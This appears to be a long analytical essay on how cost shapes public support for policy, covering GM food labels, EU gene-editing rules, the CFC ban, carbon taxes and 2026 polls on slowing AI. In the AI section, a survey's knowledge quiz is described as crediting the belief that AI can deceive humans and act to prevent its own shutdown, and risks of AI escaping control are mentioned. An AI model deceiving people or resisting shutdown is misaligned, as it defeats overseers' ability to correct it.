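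Distrust made official reassurance less useful. In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease had probably killed people. The first GM soya arrived that autumn. The Sentience Institute's history of GM food quotes a woman in London who told researchers that year, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry."

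Compulsory labels on genetically engineered food reduced opposition to it in the US state of Vermont, although companies had long feared that labels would frighten customers. Vermont's labelling law took effect on 1 July 2016, and a federal law replaced it 27 days later, as IFT's *Labeling may decrease opposition to genetically engineered food* explains. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared attitudes in Vermont with those in the country as a whole, before and after the labels became compulsory. Opposition in Vermont fell by 19 per cent relative to the national trend.

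The comparison has a flaw, which Purdue University's *Ag economists* acknowledges. The Vermont survey asked how much people supported or opposed such food, while the national survey asked how concerned they were about it. Something that changed concern but not opposition could therefore look like an effect of the labels. Some large manufacturers also put the labels on food they sold nationwide, which would make the true effect harder to see. Still, even this design would probably have revealed a large scare, and it showed none. A label lets people avoid the food if they want to, and people accept other risks more easily when they have that kind of control. European labels gave shoppers much less control, because there was hardly any labelled food to accept or refuse.

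### Gene editing and the European law of 2026

Newer methods, the best known being CRISPR, can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. Europeans made a similar distinction long before it became law. In a 2010 survey of 15,650 people in the EU, 57.1 per cent thought governments should encourage putting genes from one kind of apple into another, but only 31.4 per cent thought so when the gene came from a different species, according to Atlas of Science's *Public attitudes to GM food*. The gap suggests that many people object more to what they find unnatural than to laboratory work on food itself.

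In 2018 the EU's highest court nevertheless ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the rules for GM crops. The European Commission proposed relaxing this requirement in 2023. The member states' governments adopted new rules in April 2026, and the European Parliament approved them on 17 June. The resulting Regulation 2026/1388 sorts plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs) into two categories (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*).

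| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | All others |
| Before sale | Authorities check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation, as for GM crops |
| National bans on growing them | No | Yes |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reported that Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide could not qualify for NGT-1. Those were the main traits of the first GM crops. Supporters of the law talk about low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and maize that survives drought. Shoppers could see the benefit of at least the wheat.

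The regulation is poor evidence that the European public has changed its mind. Legislators passed it without a public vote, mainly to help farmers, strengthen food security and compete with other countries. It also doesn't change the rules for older GM crops, and edited farm animals and microbes still have no comparable route to approval.

The new rules will apply from 2028. Seed from NGT-1 plants will carry a label, but food made from the plants will not. Shoppers who object will be able to buy organic food. Most others will not know whether their bread is gene-edited, so sales of gene-edited bread will be very weak evidence of whether they mind.

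## Spray cans and carbon taxes: giving up benefits to avoid a global harm

A shopper who avoids gene-edited bread changes what she eats, but if she gives up spray deodorant to protect the ozone layer, she gets almost nothing in return, because one person's cans make no measurable difference to the atmosphere. The same is true of one driver's petrol and the climate. Both harms build up over decades, and nobody can see their own share of them. Americans nevertheless cut their use of aerosols sharply before any national law required it, while voters in Washington State, one of the more liberal states, twice refused to tax carbon.

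### The ozone hypothesis

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are nonflammable, nontoxic gases that hardly react with anything, which made them ideal for spray cans and refrigerators. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability was dangerous. CFCs would drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed this damage when they made the prediction.

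That November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC spray cans at once. It had a Harvard forecast that the ozone layer would shrink by 10 per cent within 15 years if use continued at the same rate, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). The commission refused in July 1975 for lack of evidence (NJIT, *Additional Dates of Interest*). By then Oregon had passed its own ban, and SC Johnson, a large maker of household sprays, had stopped using CFCs, although one industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study.

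In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the theory but advised the government to delay regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway. They issued the ban on 17 March 1978, according to EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States*, and it began to take effect that October.

Much of the decline came before the ban. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that aerosols released 511 million pounds of fluorocarbons in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41 per cent. Other accounts report that American demand for sprays fell by more than half, or by two-thirds. Those figures may refer to cans sold rather than gas released, and EPA's figure is the most cautious.

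The 41 per cent figure also overstates how much people gave up. Many manufacturers had switched to other propellants or to mechanical pumps, so someone could keep buying the same brand of hairspray and still be counted in the reduction. The EPA told consumers that they might not notice any difference in their favourite sprays.

The substitutes were also cheap. The CPSC, which had turned down the petition, later joined the ban and published the EPA's estimates of the ban's cost. The aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, but consumers might save $58 million to $240 million, or roughly 25 cents to a dollar per American. If a substitute is just as good and slightly cheaper, even a weak desire to do the right thing is enough to make someone switch.

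### Refrigerators were different

Aerosols accounted for 61.8 per cent of American use of the two main CFCs in 1974 and refrigerants for 23.8 per cent, according to Bohm's *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*. The ban covered only "non-essential" sprays. It exempted some medical products, a warning device for mines and certain insect sprays, and it did not cover refrigerators or air conditioners. Resources' *Spray Cans and Ozone Depletion* explains that limits on refrigeration, air conditioning and plastics involved important economic trade-offs, and that EPA was still only considering these limits.

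Consumers made the same distinction. No popular movement arose to give up refrigerators, though the gas inside them did the same damage once it escaped. World production of CFCs fell for some years after 1974, then rose again as other uses grew. The spray can episode therefore shows that people will abandon a product with a good substitute, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have sacrificed a benefit they valued.

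Governments eventually restricted CFCs in refrigeration. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. By then chemical companies were developing replacement refrigerants. These cost more than CFCs, but the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and people did not have to give up their refrigerators.

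The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. In 1997, before countries agreed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, it voted 95–0 against any such treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the responses differed because Americans expected a great deal of protection at little cost from the Montreal Protocol, and little protection at great cost from Kyoto. As Orszag and Dinan describe his argument in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Britain was reluctant to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. A general national attitude to the environment cannot easily explain why each country supported one set of limits and resisted the other.

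### What people say they would pay for the climate

Most people say they would pay to limit climate change when asked in general terms. Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*. They found that 69 per cent were willing to contribute 1 per cent of their income, and 89 per cent wanted more political action. But respondents guessed, on average, that only 43 per cent of others in their country would contribute, according to Our World in Data.

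One reading is that people underestimate how many others are willing to contribute, and would do more if they knew. Another is that they overstate their own willingness but judge other people's realistically. Andre and colleagues also compared the 1 per cent answer with real donations by 2,000 Americans, who divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Those who said they would contribute 1 per cent gave more, so the answer is some indication of what people will do. But giving away part of a windfall is easier than paying a higher bill every month.

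Support is much lower in American polls that name a monthly charge. AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about a law to combat climate change that would raise household energy costs by a stated amount. Each respondent saw one amount, chosen at random.

| Extra cost per month | Support, 2021 | Support, 2025 | Oppose, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
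| $1 | 52% | 38% | 40% |
| $10 | 35% | 30% | 42% |
| $20 | 37% | 29% | 42% |
| $40 | 32% | 24% | 48% |
| $75 | 27% | 18% | 53% |
| $100 | 31% | 22% | 47% |

*The remainder mostly neither supported nor opposed the law.*

For an American household earning $80,000 a year, 1 per cent of income is about $67 a month. Only around a fifth of Americans supported a charge of that size.

The poll also shows that the amount matters little to many people. Raising the charge from $1 to $100 lowered support by 16 points and increased opposition by only seven. Some of this reflects the insensitivity to scale also found in surveys about road safety. But 40 per cent opposed paying even $1, which hardly anyone would notice on a bill. They must object to something other than the amount, such as the tax itself, the government that would collect it or the idea that climate change needs a remedy.

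*About half of Americans view climate and energy policy as very important* highlights the fall in support for the $1 charge since 2021. It was published by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), which funds the poll. Support had fallen to 38 per cent by 2023 but rose to 45 per cent in 2024. Only 228 people answered the $1 question in 2021, so the starting point is imprecise, but support was lower in 2025 than in 2021 at every price.

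EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) reports that Americans in the latest wave were willing to pay an average of about $29 a month, the lowest inflation-adjusted figure in a decade of polling. Most people were unwilling to pay a monthly fee, but a minority would pay a lot and so raised the average, just as some high bids raised the average bid for insurance against rare losses.

People seem somewhat more willing to pay when the question is asked differently. In April, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters how much they would personally pay each year in taxes and higher costs. Thirty-eight per cent said they would pay nothing, 15 per cent said $50 and 16 per cent said $100, so the median answer was $50, or about $4 a month. People may find it easier to name a small sum than to support a law that makes them pay it.

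People are also happier with a carbon tax when companies pay it. In 2026, 62 per cent of Americans told EPIC's pollsters that companies should pay one. Companies would pass much of the tax on to customers, so many of those respondents were supporting a charge on themselves that the pollsters had not mentioned.

### Two defeats in Washington State

Voters in Washington State decided on two carbon taxes within two years. The economist who led the campaign for the 2016 measure, Initiative 732, hoped to attract conservatives by using the revenue to cut other taxes. Several environmental groups and the state Democratic Party disliked this design and either opposed the measure or declined to support it. Many of the same groups then wrote Initiative 1631, calling the charge a "fee" and directing the revenue to environmental projects.

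| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per ton of carbon dioxide | $15, then $25 after six months, then rising slowly | $15, rising by $2 a year |
| Use of the revenue | Lower sales and manufacturing taxes, payments to low-paid workers | Clean air and energy (70%), water and forests (25%), affected communities (5%) |
| Spending by supporters | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Spending by opponents | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
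| Voted yes | 40.8% | 43.4% |

Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared these votes with a national online survey they ran on the day of the 2018 election and the day before. They described the 2018 measure in nearly the same words as the ballot and asked people outside Washington how they would vote on a similar one in their own state. After they weighted the answers to match the country's voters, 67 per cent were in favour, about 24 points more than the measure's share of the vote in Washington.

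Some of that gap comes from the sample. The respondents did small paid tasks on Amazon's online marketplace and were younger and more liberal than voters in general. Weighting corrected for this well enough to predict votes for the House of Representatives, but the survey still overestimated support for the carbon fee within Washington. People who take such surveys may care more about the environment than other voters of the same age and party.

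To estimate the effect of the campaign itself, the team compared respondents in Washington with people elsewhere who had similar politics and backgrounds. Those in Washington were about 20 percentage points less likely to support the fee. They answered 11 other questions on energy and the environment, such as whether to rejoin the Kyoto process, much as other Americans did, which suggests that they were not less concerned about the environment in general. When the team repeated the comparison for each of the other 49 states, none showed as large a drop.

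Anderson and colleagues conclude that living through a real campaign lowered support by about 20 points, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 30. Opponents told voters that the "fee" was a tax, and voters may have become more cautious once they were deciding on a real change. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else peculiar to carbon taxes in Washington, such as voters having rejected one two years earlier. Local polling suggests a late decline too. A month before the vote, the Elway Poll had the measure ahead by 50 to 36 per cent, with 14 per cent undecided. Even if every undecided voter had chosen no, the measure would have tied. But the poll sampled only 400 people, so sampling error could account for much of the apparent decline.

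The national survey's question also left out the price. It described "pollution fees" on the sources of greenhouse gases and listed the benefits the money would pay for. The team estimated that either tax would cost the average person $266 a year over the long run, or about $22 a month. AP-NORC's 2025 question included a price, and 29 per cent supported a $20 charge while 42 per cent opposed it. Among those who took a side, 41 per cent were in favour, very close to both results in Washington.

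The match is partly luck. Washington is more liberal than the country, the polls and votes took place in different years, and the same calculation with the 2024 poll gives 47 per cent. Still, poll results come far closer to the votes when the question includes the price. Much of the apparent gap between polls and votes may therefore come from asking people about different things.

### Energy bills, rebates and ideology

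Anderson and colleagues compared neighbourhoods to estimate how much the cost affected votes. People who drive to work and live in large houses would have paid more, and their neighbourhoods voted yes less often than others with similar politics and incomes. The team used the size of that difference to estimate how many votes each extra dollar lost, and could then express the whole result in dollars.

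| Average value to voters, per person per year | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher energy costs | −$266 | −$266 |
| Everything else in the measure | −$81 | +$19 |
| Total | −$347 | −$247 |

The 2016 measure was supposed to return about as much in tax cuts as it collected, yet voters behaved as if those cuts were worth nothing. The state's forecasters expected the measure to lose revenue, its sponsors expected a gain, and the Sightline Institute, an environmental think tank, expected a small loss. Given this disagreement, voters had some reason to doubt that they would get their money back.

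In the days before the 2018 vote, economists sent information about carbon taxes to more than 285,000 people. The information raised support slightly, mainly where the message explained that the measure reserved the revenue for particular purposes. This is good evidence that doubts about the revenue lost the measure votes, although the doubts may have come from not knowing the plan as much as from distrusting the government.

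The team estimates that each $100 cut in the yearly cost would have added about three points to the 2018 measure's share of the vote. Removing the full $266 would have raised that share from 43 to about 51 per cent, enough for a narrow win, though nearly half the voters would still have opposed the measure. The estimate assumes that commuters differ from their neighbours only in what they would pay and in what the team could measure. If drivers also dislike environmental rules for other reasons, the estimate exaggerates the effect of cost.

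Ideology explained far more of the variation in support between neighbourhoods than expected energy costs did. The team measured ideology by how each neighbourhood voted on 12 other ballot measures, and this alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation. Expected energy costs differed little between neighbourhoods, so they could not explain much of the variation, though they could still have lowered support everywhere. Changing the use of the revenue shifted support only slightly, with the 2018 measure gaining 3.3 points in liberal neighbourhoods and losing 0.7 in conservative ones. Even if all the left-leaning neighbourhoods had shifted as much as the most liberal did, the measure would have received less than 48 per cent of the vote.

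In a 2022 revision, Anderson and colleagues forecast that no other state is liberal enough to pass either measure. The 2019 version had forecast that the spending plan would narrowly pass in Vermont, with 50.2 per cent of the vote. Both forecasts assume that voters elsewhere would face a campaign like Washington's.

### Keeping a carbon price and avoiding a new one

Washington's legislature eventually passed a carbon price in 2021 without first putting it to voters. The law caps emissions and makes large polluters buy permits, in a market that opened in 2023. BP, which had spent $13 million against the 2018 measure, supported this one. Opponents blamed the market for the state's high petrol prices and collected enough signatures for a vote on repeal. In November 2024, 62 per cent of voters chose to keep the law.

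Voters may have kept the carbon market for reasons other than liking carbon pricing. Its defenders raised far more money than the campaign for repeal, and the ballot carried a statement that repeal would cut funding for transport, clean air and renewable energy. That money was already paying for real projects, including bill credits for some households, so voters no longer had to trust a promise about where it would go. By 2024 repeal was also the option that would change what voters were used to. Swiss voters similarly refused new nuclear reactors but kept the old ones.

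Two Swiss climate votes help isolate the effect of a visible cost. In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of voters rejected a law that would have let fuel importers add up to 12 centimes to a litre of petrol and would have added a charge of 30 to 120 francs to plane tickets. Much of the revenue would have gone back to residents and businesses. Two years later, 59.1 per cent approved a law that committed the country to net-zero emissions by 2050. It offered about 3 billion francs in subsidies, mostly for new heating systems, and contained no new taxes.

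The Swiss People's Party, the country's largest, campaigned against both laws, so a change in party positions does not explain the difference of nearly 11 points. Taxpayers would still pay for the second law, but through the general budget, where few people would notice the cost. The two votes also differed in other ways. In 2021, two proposals to restrict pesticides on the same ballot brought out many rural voters, and by 2023 Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given people another reason to want less oil and gas. The later law also left many of the hard decisions about how to reach net zero for future votes.

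### Why spray cans were easier

How much people had to give up and how good the substitutes were explain much of the contrast between CFCs and carbon. Replacing a propellant changed one component of a few products, while fossil fuels heat houses, move cars and run factories. Magraw (2008) argues that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more would have to change. In 1975 a pump spray worked almost as well as an aerosol. A commuter in 2018 would have had to change cars or jobs to avoid the carbon fee.

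But cheap substitutes alone did not make people switch. European shoppers could have changed to pumps and roll-ons as easily as Americans, but most did not. World use of these gases fell by about 15 per cent in 1975 because of bad publicity, and all of the decrease was in the United States, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*. Americans accounted for about half of world use, so their use must have fallen by about 30 per cent that year. American newspapers and television had covered the danger heavily, and the threat of skin cancer made it easy to picture.

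Believing that a problem is urgent does not by itself make people willing to pay to address it. In EPIC's 2026 poll, 94 per cent of Americans reported experiencing extreme heat, drought, wildfire, bad air or something similar in the past year, and about half called climate policy very or extremely important, but most still refused to pay a monthly fee. Concern seems to change behaviour much less when people have to give up a lot to act on it.

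Campaign spending could explain part of the decline in support in 2018, but it fits the 2016 result poorly. Anderson and colleagues cite Californian evidence that initiatives starting with 51 per cent support end with about 40 per cent when opponents spend twice as much as supporters. In 2016, supporters spent twice as much as opponents, yet their measure did worse than the 2018 one.

Partisanship matters more now than it did for ozone. The aerosol ban began under a Republican president and took effect under a Democrat, and Ronald Reagan, a Republican, signed the Montreal treaty. EPIC reports that 69 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans considered climate policy important in 2025. This division makes a national carbon tax very hard to pass, but it does not explain why a state carbon tax failed twice in a state that Democrats usually win comfortably. The division was not inevitable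 either. If protecting the ozone layer had required Americans to give up air conditioning, the parties might well have divided over that too.

Substitutes for fossil fuels are improving, and people's reasons for choosing them resemble those of aerosol buyers in the 1970s. In the 2025 AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of Americans called saving money on petrol a major reason to buy an electric car, while 31 per cent said the same of reducing their own effect on the climate. In an EPIC poll taken after petrol prices rose in 2026, 74 per cent said they would buy one to save money on fuel, up from 68 per cent, but 80 per cent said the cars cost too much.

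## Slowing AI in opinion polls: answers with and without a cost attached

In AP-NORC's 2025 climate poll, fewer than four in ten Americans supported a law that would cost them even $1 a month. By contrast, when pollsters ask about slowing artificial intelligence (AI), some name no cost and others name one without saying how large it is.

Slowing AI would mean limiting how quickly companies develop or release more capable systems. One argument for doing so is that a powerful system might cause a catastrophe by escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage. A slowdown would also delay any benefits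 of more capable systems, such as new medicines.

### Questions that name no cost

In another AP-NORC poll, from late September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center found almost the same figure in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a May poll by YouGov and The Economist, 71 per cent said that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

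| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February, 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September, 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | almost none |

Sixteen per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers about pace. The share saying "too fast" was the same in both, so people without a firm view may settle on "about right" or "too slow" when they have to choose. Opinion may also have shifted between February and September. In the later poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said "too fast", a smaller partisan gap than on climate policy.

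People can say that AI is developing too fast without supporting any particular remedy. Questions about regulation come a little closer to measuring support for a policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in which 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent said too much. Even among the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 per cent said too little. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whether the government was regulating AI use enough, 74 per cent said it was not, up from 69 per cent a year earlier.

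AP-NORC also asked people to rate possible government priorities one at a time. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half gave promoting innovation that rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. The ratings rank the priorities, but nobody had to give up innovation to get more control, and many people must have rated both highly.

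CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans want AI to develop more slowly but not to stop, and that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey also found limited support for stopping. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether they agreed with two statements that mention benefits.

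| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| "Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence" | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

The researchers had told respondents that AI includes self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, so some people were probably defending products they already used. Someone who likes a music app may still want to stop companies from building a system that outperforms every human expert.

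### A pause until safety is proven

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, sponsored a survey of 2,000 American adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results. Respondents read a description of "expert-level" AI, which could do original research, treat patients or run a company without supervision. They later read about "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best people at almost every mental task. Both descriptions included supporters' expectations of great benefits and critics' warnings of serious risks.

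Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents judged these two different policies separately, and at least roughly a third must have supported both. Some people seem to have agreed with whatever they read. Among those who knew least about AI, the pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39 per cent supported unrestricted development.

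Many people supported a pause even though they thought AI could be useful. Eighty-three per cent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 70 per cent said the same of economic growth. Fewer, 64 per cent, said the possibility of systems pursuing their own goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop it. Most respondents therefore accepted both the case for expert-level AI and the case against it. In the experiments on affect, by contrast, people who saw high benefits tended to see low risks.

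People with high knowledge scores were more likely than others to accept both cases. Bryson Gillette takes this as a sign that knowledge leads to caution. But respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so the score partly measured whether they already believed AI was dangerous.

The biggest omission in the question about a pause is how long the pause would last. A pause "until safety is proven" might last six months, or it might never end if nobody can prove safety satisfactorily. Supporters who imagined six months were agreeing to a much smaller sacrifice than those who imagined an endless pause. Alfred Vellucci, the Cambridge mayor, wanted a 100 per cent guarantee before Harvard could experiment with recombinant DNA, and by that standard the research would never have begun.

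### Slower progress and competition with China

Other pollsters have told respondents that caution has a drawback. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a Gallup survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covers a Harris poll in which the drawback was delayed breakthroughs. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports for Fox News on a poll that asked respondents to choose between managing risks and staying ahead of China. The polling firm Change Research asked about China more bluntly, as Swartz (2026) explains in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

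| Poll | Cautious option | Faster option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US adults | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules | 80% to 9% |
| Axios Harris, 2025, US adults | Create AI slowly and get it right first time, even if breakthroughs are late | Create it quickly, despite mistakes | 77% to 23% |
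| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead to China | Avoid stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |

*The options are paraphrased.*

Around 80 per cent chose caution when the question named a cost, while only 64 per cent told AP-NORC, which named none, that AI was developing too fast. The difference probably comes from the choice of answers rather than the mention of a cost. AP-NORC offered a separate answer for people who think the present pace is about right. If they had to choose between careful and rapid development, they would probably choose careful. Gallup's cautious option was to "maintain" rules, which people could choose without wanting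 any change. The 80 per cent therefore includes people who do not want AI to slow down from its present pace.

Gallup's wording also combined AI safety with data security, so a respondent worried about stolen bank details would give the same answer as one worried about human extinction. In most of these polls, the faster option also had a stated drawback, such as mistakes or weaker safety rules. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters, without stating any drawback, whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. Protecting the public interest led by 80% to 19% (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The split was almost the same when the alternative was staying ahead of China.

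The questions about China pose the hardest trade-off of these, because Americans value the lead in AI that they would be giving up. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In March 2025, Change Research found that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but most also preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. In the 2026 poll, Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than opposed it.

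However, respondents may not have believed that stricter rules would make America lose its lead. Change Research said only that the country would "potentially" lose it, and a voter who thinks that unlikely gives up very little by choosing regulation. The pollsters also didn't explain what losing the lead would involve, which might be slightly worse chatbots or a weaker military.

The two Fox News polls also suggest that support for slowing AI depends on what people would have to give up, at least for some groups. In December, when the alternative was staying ahead of China, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favor a slower pace. In May, when the alternative was innovation, 88 per cent of the older group put the public interest first, compared with 66 per cent of the younger group. Older voters may worry more about China and care less about new products. Estimates for age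 groups are less precise than those for the whole sample, but the May gap of 22 points is large.

### How the alternative changes support for a ban

Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on what else people can choose. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute, which favours regulation, recruited them from online panels that people sign up to join, and weighted the answers to match the electorate. It had them choose between pairs of policies:

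- Under mandatory standards, companies would have to prevent their most advanced models from helping to create biological weapons or evading human control.
- Under a temporary ban, nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.
- Under no regulation, users alone would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
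|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centre, or one with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centre, or one with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

*The remaining respondents were not sure.*

The temporary ban is similar to the pause that just under two-thirds supported in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Support for the ban was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation, but 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory standards. The institute interprets the 63 per cent more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition. Much of the support for a pause in other polls may likewise come from people who want the government to act but would accept something less than a pause.

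The same voters answered questions that offered no alternative. Eighty-two per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At least 48 per cent must have both agreed with this and chosen standards over a ban. Those answers can be consistent, because the standards covered human control and the ban would have applied to any system more powerful than today's, even one well short of human intelligence. But a campaigner who quoted only the 82 per cent would mislead people about how many voters want to halt development.

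A campaigner on the other side could misuse the 66 per cent figure. If companies could not meet standards strict enough to stop every system from evading human control, those standards might delay new models as much as a ban would. The survey doesn't show what these voters would want in that case, because nobody told them how demanding the standards would be or what people would have to give up for them.

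Support for banning local data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with guardrails. Given that choice, 47 per cent of voters accepted the data centre. The institute also writes that 72 per cent of Democrats and 76 per cent of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails, but those figures must come from a question in which the only alternative was a data centre without them.

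### Jobs, loss of control and extinction

People who want AI to slow down may be worried about dangers other than catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73 per cent in 2025. A slowdown would give workers more time to adapt even if advanced AI turned out to be perfectly safe, so support for a slowdown is by itself weak evidence of how people value a lower chance of disaster.

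When pollsters asked about dangers separately, people rated extinction about as highly as the others as a reason not to develop advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 66 per cent called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and the same share said this about systems becoming impossible to control. For expert-level AI, 61 per cent called mass unemployment a good reason not to develop it. These differences are small, and the unemployment figure is for a different kind of AI. The ratings also do not show which danger would change a person's mind. In a study by Coleman and colleagues, people said extinction would be bad but ranked preventing it sixth out of eight priorities.

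Americans' overall view of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026. In Gallup's research with Bentley University, the share who believed that AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent among all adults, and from 36 to 47 per cent among people under 30. The figure for all adults had been 40 per cent in 2023, before it fell. An argument that failed to persuade people in 2025 might work better now, but it might fail again if the fear of losing jobs fades.

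More Americans are using AI, even as public opinion of it has worsened. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. In an NBC News poll early in 2026, 57 per cent of registered voters said the costs of AI outweigh its benefits, while 34 per cent said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). Someone may find a chatbot useful for cooking and still think AI is bad for the country.

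### A choice experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tried to measure how much weight people put on safety when they also have other things to consider. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random. A survey company recruited at least 2,000 people in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education.

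Each person made nine choices, each between two proposals for regulation shown side by side. Three choices were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set, they read a short passage on the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | "people's safety against AI harms" | "technological innovation in AI" |
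| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

A proposal might, for example, aim at safety, come from technology firms and apply internationally. Because the features varied at random, proposals that aimed at safety were otherwise similar, on average, to those that aimed at innovation. Apart from chance, any difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the aim itself.

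People chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but those gaps were about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 per cent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so respondents could not choose between safety and innovation. When both aimed at safety, safety proposals were chosen half the time, since respondents picked one and rejected the other. To reach 56 per cent overall, they must have been chosen about 60 per cent of the time when paired with innovation proposals (0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × 60.5 = 56).

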